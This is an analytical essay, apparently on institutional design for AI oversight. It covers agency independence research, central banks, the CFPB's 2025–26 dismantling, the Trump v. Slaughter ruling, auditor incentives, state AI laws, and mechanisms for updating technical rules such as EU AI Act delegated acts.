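The last row is surprising because a board is the classic form of an independent agency. Lewis suggests that boards are easier targets because they are slow and inefficient. By his estimates, a board whose members have fixed terms but no party balance would last slightly less time than an agency with a single head and neither protection (0.5 × 1.5, or about 0.77 using unrounded figures). Adding party balance by law would make the board last about two and a half times as long.

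The evidence for the individual devices is uneven. Only 23 agencies had party balance, and many agencies had several of the devices at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The result for fixed terms is the weakest and is not statistically significant at the usual level. Control over money has a large and clear effect, which fits Barkow's emphasis on funding, although Lewis measured freedom from the president's budget office, not from Congress.

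Lewis thinks insulated agencies survive because the president cannot steer them, so they stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants and Congress has less reason to close them. He assumed this closeness, because nobody had a measure of policy that works across agencies. One piece of evidence for his view is that agencies with fixed terms and party balance seem to last longer, even though these features do not make an agency legally harder to close. Insulation does not make an agency safe from politics, though. The risk of closure in a given year was about 65% higher when the White House had changed party since the agency's creation, and about 60% higher when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

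In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued that an agency's risk of closure rises during its early years and falls later, whereas the traditional view was that it falls steadily with age. They reasoned that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned enough about its performance. The American data showed this pattern. They also found fewer closures when public money was tight, perhaps because closing an agency costs money before it saves any. If AI oversight bodies follow the same pattern, those founded since 2023 are now in the years when closure is most likely. The UK's AI Security Institute also lacks the most basic of Lewis's protections, because no statute created it.

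### Independence on paper and in practice

Counting closed agencies is easy but misses those that stay open and take orders, so political scientists have tried to measure independence itself. Fabrizio Gilardi scored European regulators between 0 and 1 based on their statutes, giving points for long terms, protected leaders, separate budgets and powers that no ministry shares. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop objected that such indices weight their items arbitrarily. In 2012 they replaced the fixed weights with a statistical model like those examiners use to find which questions best separate strong students from weak ones.

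A statutory score is useful only if it predicts behaviour. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Hanretty and Koop found that regulators with more independence in law also had more in practice, and that a country's general respect for the rule of law mattered too. Martino Maggetti, however, had compared 16 European regulators in detail in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies, and those that belonged to networks of foreign regulators, were more likely to be independent in practice.

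Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined over 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get a post when the agency had more legal independence. The reason may be that a government takes more care over whom it appoints when it can no longer give the agency orders.

These findings concern different routes of influence, so they conflict less than they seem to. A law that blocks instructions from a minister may well reduce instructions, as Hanretty and Koop found, and also give the minister more reason to appoint someone loyal. An AI law that protected the head of a regulator from dismissal but let one minister choose that person would close off only influence through instructions.

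### What central banks show

Central banks are the best-studied independent agencies, because their results appear in monthly inflation figures. In theory, a government that cuts interest rates to win an election raises employment only temporarily. If workers and firms expect 2% inflation and the government produces 5%, real wages fall and firms hire more people. But workers then learn to expect 5% and demand higher wages, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. A central bank without the government's electoral incentive can keep inflation expectations low.

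Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, had average inflation of about 3%, while New Zealand and Spain, whose central banks were the least independent, had about 8%. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent banks, so low inflation did not seem to harm either. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better indicator of independence. In Argentina, the average governor lasted only about a year.

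Correlations like these cannot show that the law produced low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation may produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. West Germans, who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, might have punished an inflationary government whatever the law said. Studies that follow countries through changes in their laws provide better evidence. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that reforms lowered inflation mainly where politicians faced moderate constraints. Where constraints were weak, governments ignored the new law, and where they were strong, policy was already sound. They also found signs that governments spent more after losing control of monetary policy, as the theory of substitution predicts. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) reported more favorable results from 118 developing countries,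 where they linked greater legal independence to lower inflation.

A statute sometimes does little to protect an agency's independence. Turkish law grants the central bank autonomy, but President Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

The case for central bank independence applies only partly to AI. Governments face a similar temptation, because relaxing a safety rule brings growth now and possible harm later. But a central bank has one main target, and anyone can see within a year or two that it has missed. An AI regulator tries to prevent rare disasters. Several years without a disaster might mean that the regulator works well, that it is lucky, or that it was never needed, so the public would learn much more slowly whether it deserves its independence.

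### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its designers knew the literature on capture and gave it strong protection. A single director ran it for a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for cause. Its funding came from the Federal Reserve, so it did not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Metzger saw the 2010 law as an unusual opportunity to test theories of agency structure.

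The CFPB director's protection from removal failed first. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a single director could not have it, and the next two presidents each replaced the director they inherited. In February 2025 Donald Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting head. Vought's team told much of the staff to stop working, and by late 2025 the bureau had been non-functional for most of the year, according to PBS's *Trump nominates new CFPB director*.

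The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff. After courts stopped it, it proposed cutting about two-thirds, which a federal appeals court blocked in June 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). Meanwhile, the bureau announced that it would move all staff to Washington, which was likely to make many resign. The journalist Jade Lozada reported that the bureau had just over 1,100 employees while the second plan was before the court, down from 1,700 before Trump returned to office. In July the bureau and its union agreed to freeze mass lay-offs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

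The independent funding became a weakness because the Federal Reserve pays what the director requests, and Vought stopped requesting money. The Justice Department then supplied a legal reason. The statute says that the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the department concluded that there were none, so the bureau could receive nothing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach to head CFPB* (2025). In September 2026, a federal court in Oregon ruled against the refusal to request money, in a suit by a group of state attorneys general. The acting director must now request the funds the bureau needs, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), an announcement by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, one of the winning parties. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*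 (Berry, 2026) reports that two other judges had already issued similar decisions. Congress had also limited the bureau's funding lawfully in July 2025, when it cut the funding ceiling by nearly half in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

The Senate confirmation requirement did not stop any of this, because the law limits an acting head to 210 days but suspends the limit while the Senate considers a nominee. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, a subordinate of Vought's with no background in consumer protection. An administration official told reporters that nobody intended him to be confirmed. The Senate returned the nomination in January 2026, which started a new 210-day period and let Vought stay until 1 August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach nomination to be CFPB Director back to President* (2026). Mark Paoletta,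 the bureau's chief legal officer, then took over as acting director.

In June, Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the CFPB, to lead the bureau. Johnson would inherit an agency that has been largely inoperable and has spent much of its remaining effort undoing its own earlier work, according to *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026). In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, was still urging senators to confirm him in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026). Confirmation would also end the freeze on lay-offs.

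The CFPB has survived by Lewis's measure, since its statute, name and mandate are intact. The union and the attorneys general, outsiders with a right to sue, kept it from closing, along with the judges who ruled for them. Drafters of an AI law could include a funding formula that pays out automatically, so that the agency's funding does not depend on a hostile leader's request, and a right for states or staff to sue, so that somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

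What remains of the CFPB has some value because a future president could appoint a director who asks for money and reopens cases, without needing sixty votes in the Senate. Experienced staff would take years to replace, though. Both parties seem to agree that the statute matters most in the long run. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In July, Republicans asked Vought how to limit the bureau's powers by law because they did not think administrative rollbacks were enough (Berry, 2026, *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*).

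### What insulation costs

Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026) records Vought's defence that he had taken over a "weaponized" agency. The serious version of this complaint is that if voters elect a government that promised lighter regulation, a regulator that carries on as before frustrates their choice. The Supreme Court made a related point in 2010, in a case about a board whose members had two layers of protection from dismissal. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* quotes the Court's warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability".

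Insulation can also preserve mistakes. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. It had nearly every classic protection, with five members, six-year staggered terms, party balance and removal only for cause. In forty years it admitted no new airline to the main national routes, which benefited the established companies. President Carter appointed a reforming chairman in 1977, and Congress deregulated air travel the next year. The board's independence from the president did not free it from the airlines' influence, as Barkow would expect, and it probably delayed reform.

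As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because he thought transport should be "no political football". According to Lewis, Truman found as president that the scattered transport agencies he had helped to create had no coherent policy and were hard to influence, and he came to support a single department. Lewis worries that because insulated agencies live longer, they make up a growing share of the government, and each president controls less of it than the last.

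This objection, like the one against precommitment, is strongest where an agency decides questions of value. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is mostly a technical question, and a minister has little to add to it. How much risk the country should accept for faster medical research is a political question, and an AI agency with fixed terms and its own budget would have a weak claim to decide it alone.

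An agency can be independent and still be open to correction. In a 2018 study of competition authorities, Koop and Hanretty found that those with more legal independence from politicians received better ratings for their work, so insulation does not usually make an agency careless. Jamison suggests that clearer statutes, stricter disclosure, and rules that cannot be changed for a limited period can make up for weaker protection of officials from removal. After a public quarrel between the government and the head of its central bank in 1961, Canada gave the finance minister the power to overrule the bank, but only through a specific written directive that the minister must publish. No minister has issued one. An AI agency could work under the same rule, so a government that wanted to release a model the agency had blocked would have to publish an order overruling the agency.

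## Where can independence come from after Trump v. Slaughter?

Removal protection is the best-known way to insulate an agency, but Congress can no longer give it to most federal regulators. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, for any reason. The decision binds only the US federal government, so other countries and the fifty states can still protect their regulators' leaders. But it matters for AI oversight everywhere because American companies build most of the strongest models.

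### The ruling

The FTC has five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct in office. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same clause against Franklin Roosevelt. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

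In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on a debate in the First Congress, in which Madison argued that the power to remove officials belonged to the president and that legislators had no right to limit it. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the commission does plainly executive work when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. The majority overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

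Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies like the FTC over some 140 years, and that Congress had given them broad powers because no president would fully control them. She called the decision a "bait and switch". She also objected that the majority had not explained the limits of its theory, and that its reasoning could extend to junior officials and the civil service.

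Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared part of this worry. The agencies keep all their powers, and the president can now direct them together. A company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but perhaps not a new rule from another and a prosecution by a third. Congress can't easily take the powers back. It granted them by simple majority, but the president can veto their repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The president's control over these powers is therefore harder to undo than it was to create, which meets one common test of entrenchment.

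### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court kept removal protection for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had previously tried to remove a governor in the central bank's 111 years. The Court held that a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before being removed, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. The lower courts must still decide whether the allegation meets that threshold.

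Roberts also wrote this opinion, and he distinguished the Federal Reserve by its history. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816, and they were largely free of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money. The Federal Reserve continues that tradition. In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor asked why the principle should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy, when the founders were concerned about political interference in general.

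Congress probably cannot use the Federal Reserve exception by placing an AI regulator inside the central bank. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule, and infers that courts may look for founding-era precedents when other agencies claim an exception. An AI regulator has no obvious founding-era precedent.

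### What Congress can still build

The ruling bears directly on the plan that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, two years before their bill for a testing programme with an expiry date. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with "an independent oversight body". Licences would have depended on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants and shared enforcement with state attorneys general, and its staff would have worked under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

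Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a legal scholar at Georgetown, argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) that the decision prevents Congress from giving licensing power to a body whose leaders the president cannot dismiss. Congress could still create the proposed body with all its other planned features.

If drafters included removal protection anyway, they could end up with a licensing agency that the president directs. In earlier cases, the Court struck out the invalid clause and left the rest of the statute in force, so the agency would keep its power to block models. Congress could write a fallback into the law that ends the licensing power if a court strikes out the protection, but any developer that wanted to escape licensing would then have a reason to challenge the protection.

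The U.S. Supreme Court left room for some other bodies to be independent. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited a 1976 case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect from removal the leaders of an institute that tested models and published the results but could not license or punish anyone. That protection would be less secure if the institute could order a developer to hand over a model. But Sotomayor included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents, among the agencies the decision might affect. The Court also left open whether judges on specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection, so a tribunal that heard appeals over licences is another possibility.

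The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the options Congress still has for designing commissions. Congress can require a quorum, which gives the Senate some influence because withholding consent to nominees can leave too few members to act. It can also require a supermajority. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act. The president's party then needs at least one vote from outside the party. If the president dismissed the minority members, the remaining three could not act, so he could stop the commission from working but not control its decisions.

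Whether paralysis protects the public depends on what happens when the commission does nothing. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, a president who opposes oversight can prevent it by dismissing two people. If developers need a licence first, the same dismissals stop every new release, and developers will press the president to fill the seats. The supermajority rule therefore protects oversight only when combined with a licensing requirement, and the combination delays safe models when the parties quarrel.

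### Two disputes in 2026

Wilf-Townsend also uses two actions against Anthropic to show why political insulation matters. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department that barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

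On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) records that the government had never applied such a designation to an American company. Hegseth had also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the restrictions that took effect covered only the department's own use of Claude and its contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

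The department has a democratic argument. Congress and an elected president decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes a share of that decision. The department also argued that keeping Claude in its systems on those terms was a security risk. Critics answer that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and that the designation was a punishment.

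Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. She found evidence of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for the company's public criticism, and held that the department had not shown that the company's insistence on limits might lead to sabotage (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August a federal judge there ruled that designation unlawful (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

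On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security, by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The second action concerned exports. In mid-June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national anywhere in the world, and in practice Anthropic had to switch the models off for everybody. The government had reason to worry about releasing tools that could help attackers break into computer systems, as Wilf-Townsend accepts. But Anthropic had briefed officials during a two-month limited release, and it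 said the order contained no details of the security concern. Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts objected that the order was harming defenders without a compelling justification. The order did not keep Anthropic's leading models off the market for long, and in November the company released a successor, Fable 5.2.

Wilf-Townsend objects that in both actions officials acted alone, without published standards, and seemed to single out one company. This is fair as far as the record goes, but the episodes are weaker evidence for an independent AI agency than they first appear, because the Defense Department acted as a customer and the Commerce Department used export controls. Presidents would have both powers even if Congress had created a perfectly insulated AI regulator in 2023. Wilf-Townsend doesn't expect national security reviews to leave the executive branch. He argues that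 routine testing by independent experts would leave fewer openings for arbitrary orders and give outsiders evidence with which to judge them.

### Private auditors

Third-party regulation gives private organisations part of a regulator's work. An auditor might check a developer's claims about its own safety measures, or test its compliance with government standards. Supporters usually argue that private firms can pay market salaries for scarce experts and change their methods faster than an agency. Since *Slaughter*, they can add that a president cannot dismiss an auditor's head. Officials would influence auditors mainly when granting or renewing a licence, which happens every few years, whereas they can direct an agency day to day.

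Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the most developed version of private regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, and the firms would compete on cost and method. A firm that failed to deliver the outcomes would lose its licence. The outcomes, which ought to last, would be set separately from the methods, which a private regulator could change without asking a legislature.

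A market like this has a serious weakness if the regulated company chooses its regulator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the problem. Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor every year, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state regulator in 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

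Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. So auditors under the old system had been able to measure pollution accurately but lacked a reason to report it.

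The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements each contributed. Simple economics suggests that all of them matter. An auditor who would lose future fees worth *V* by giving an unfavorable report gains by lying whenever *V* is greater than *cP*, where *c* is the chance that a false report is discovered and *P* is the penalty. If a hypothetical AI developer pays its auditor $5 million a year and would otherwise keep it for five years, *V* is $25 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, only a penalty above $250 million makes lying unprofitable. When someone else assigns and pays the auditor, *V* falls to nearly zero, and a modest penalty is enough.

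This method would be harder to apply to AI than to factory pollution. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. With so few auditors and clients, random assignment would still leave each auditor dependent on the industry's goodwill and job offers. A second technician can repeat a chimney measurement, but whether a developer's safety practices are adequate is partly a matter of judgment, so auditors can slant their findings without anyone being able to prove it. The outcomes Hadfield and Clark want governments to measure are also hardest to observe for rare disasters, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both report no accidents for years.

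Similar arrangements have failed on a larger scale. Before 2008, the companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and high ratings on bad securities contributed to the financial crisis. Wilf-Townsend warns that an ineffective auditor's approval could likewise make a developer look safer than it is, and that a badly built private system could easily be worse than a good public agency. Lobbyists will also try to influence legislators on the clauses that determine who picks and pays the auditors, which the Gujarat evidence suggests are the most important.

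### How much power can private regulators have?

The Constitution limits private regulators too. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers only proposed prices and a public commission decided. In 2025 it used similar reasoning to uphold a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that some justices want to enforce this limit more strictly.

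Under these limits, an auditor whose decision alone could stop a model's release might hold too much government power for a private firm. If a federal agency has to approve the decision, then after *Slaughter* the president controls the people who approve it. Making the auditor private in name does not solve this. The board that supervises the auditors of American listed companies is formally a non-profit corporation, yet in the 2010 case about its members' double protection from dismissal, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

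Federal law can therefore probably give a private auditor secure tenure, access to evidence and the right to publish, but not the power to make the final decision. Publication would still be valuable because, if an agency head overruled an auditor who had found a model dangerous, the finding would already be public and the official would have to defend the decision. In the 2026 export dispute, the government did not disclose its evidence, and the only other account came from the company.

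Wilf-Townsend adds that insulation need not favour the companies. If a few AI developers become "national champions", a future president may want to help one of them rather than harm it. An auditor with a ten-year contract would then be useful to people who want strict enforcement. But the contract would also make a captured auditor hard to remove, so the auditor's tenure should depend on repeat tests by somebody else.

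### What the states are trying

In late July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), so there are no results yet. Connecticut's new AI law creates something closer to a regulatory market, a pilot programme in which the state approves independent organisations to assess AI systems. A pilot suits this untested idea because Connecticut can find out whether the approved organisations are willing to give bad assessments before anyone relies on their approval.

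State regulators avoid *Slaughter* most completely, because the ruling rests on the federal president's powers and does not affect state constitutions. A state may protect a commissioner from removal by its governor, or divide appointments among several officials. In 43 states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the attorney general owes the job to neither the governor nor the president. When the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped requesting funding, a group of state attorneys general won one of the court rulings against the refusal.

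Congress can override state AI laws by passing an ordinary statute, as the House tried to do in 2025 with its ten-year moratorium. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The number of states gives some protection, since opponents have to defeat each law separately or win in Congress. But states lack some of what a national regulator needs, since they have no general right to classified evidence about what models can do and few can pay a team able to test them.

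### Congress's own experts, and the courts

Congress could instead hire its own experts, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Founded in 1972, the office advised committees on scientific questions and wrote about 750 reports. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which kept its work balanced but did not protect it from annual budget votes. In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for savings stopped its funding, though Congress has never repealed the office's statute.

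The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has lasted since 1921. Its head serves for fifteen years, and only Congress can remove that person, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president may veto. An AI unit with that kind of leadership could test models, question agencies and publish findings without the president's permission. It could not issue licences or impose fines, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Its access to models would depend on developers' cooperation or on subpoenas, so a hostile congressional majority could leave it with little to test.

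Courts are a last resort when an agency does nothing. Federal judges can order an agency to take action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but in 2004 the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific steps that a statute requires. Since 1985 it has also generally refused to review an agency's decision not to pursue a particular company. A judge could therefore enforce an AI law that required a regulator to publish test results within sixty days, but would have almost nothing to enforce in a law that only told the regulator to "promote safe development."

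Someone also has to be entitled to sue. Federal courts require a concrete injury, which a person who fears a future AI disaster usually cannot show. States and rival developers are better placed to show one. A developer that paid for the required tests while a competitor skipped them can cite lost sales, so a statute that let such companies sue would give part of the industry a role in defending the rules. The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley plan would also have let people sue the maker of an AI system that harmed them, but that helps only after the harm has occurred.

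Even a successful suit often takes years, and the resulting decision may not be a good one. Congress created a quicker remedy in its 1984 amendments to the hazardous waste law. If the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for setting treatment standards, a ban on burying the untreated wastes in landfills would take effect automatically. This gave companies that needed to dispose of waste a reason to want the agency to finish its work. An AI law could do the same by making a strict testing duty apply whenever the regulator fails to issue a workable one on time.

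## How can technical rules be updated without reopening the law?

The threat of a strict default can push a regulator to issue its first rules on time. Those rules will go out of date, and if the details are in the statute, only the legislature can change them. Legislatures have several ways to delegate updates while keeping control of a law's purpose. These methods differ in who decides, how long a change takes and who can block it.

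### Numbers in the statute

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to food law in 1958, barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Laboratories at the time could rarely detect a chemical below parts per million. Within a few decades they could detect parts per billion, so the clause came to cover traces that nobody could have measured in 1958. In 1987 a federal appeals court applied a similar clause on colourings to a dye for which the FDA had estimated a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion at most. The FDA wanted to disregard such a small risk, but the court held that the statute did not allow it.

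The clause also applied to pesticide residues in some processed foods, where it could keep a new pesticide off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. Congress exempted pesticides in 1996 and instead required "a reasonable certainty" that residues do no harm. The clause still governs other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because of tumours in male rats, although it said the mechanism that causes them does not occur in people. Supporters see a benefit in this rigidity, since a company can't lobby an agency over the safe dose when the law treats no dose as safe.

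The fixed number in AI laws is usually an amount of money or computation. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. Critics say the $100 million figure was obsolete within months, because in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the leading ones and reported that its final training run cost about $5.6 million. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. Supporters of the bill can reply that new dangers tend to appear first in the most expensive models, which the bill would have covered.

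A fixed computation threshold can become too high or too low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, so a law meant to cover every model with that capability would need a lower threshold. But developers have also made their largest training runs four or five times bigger each year, so a law meant to cover only the few leading models would need a higher one. The legislature has to decide which models it wants to cover before anyone can update the threshold correctly.

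### Fixed lines and a licensing authority

British law on embryo research sets some limits that only Parliament may change and leaves other decisions to a specialist body. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody may keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days or place one in an animal. Within those limits, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses each clinic and research project, inspects them and revises its own code of practice. Its chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and most of its members come from outside those fields, which makes it harder for the profession to capture the regulator.

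When a change needs more democratic approval than a licence but less than a new Act, ministers propose regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. In 2015 MPs voted 382 to 128 to allow a technique that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. The authority licensed the first clinic in 2017 and considers each patient's case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born using the technique.

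The system works less well when something falls outside its definitions. The 1990 Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but cloning later made it possible to create one without fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court held that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along. Researchers now grow embryo-like structures directly from stem cells, and the Act doesn't cover these structures.

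### What the European Commission may change

Under EU law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, may similarly let the Commission change the "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts, but they must decide the essential parts themselves. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants. The power also covers documentation requirements and the compute threshold for the most capable general-purpose models.

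The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must change this figure when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and hardware, but the text does not specify whether the figure should rise or fall. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

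The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the change and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either has three months to object and can extend this by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or, in the Council, a weighted majority of national governments. If neither institution objects, the change takes effect, whereas an ordinary EU law changes only if both vote for it.

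The power lasts five years from August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the end, and the power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though changes already in force would stay. Like a sunset clause, this arrangement lets Parliament and the Council reconsider the power, but it does not lapse if no vote is held.

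*Article 112* also requires the European Commission to check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and to evaluate the law more broadly by August 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission has already adopted its first yearly report. If a review finds a gap in the high-risk list, the Commission can fill it with a delegated act. Changing the list of banned practices or core definitions such as "AI system" requires a new law. In July 2026 the EU needed such a law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, to ban systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and to narrow the term "safety component".

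Much of the practical detail is in technical standards and a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how both are written. A European standards committee, whose members come largely from industry, writes the standards for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act gives developers the leading role in drafting the code. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the first code, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, and 24 developers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

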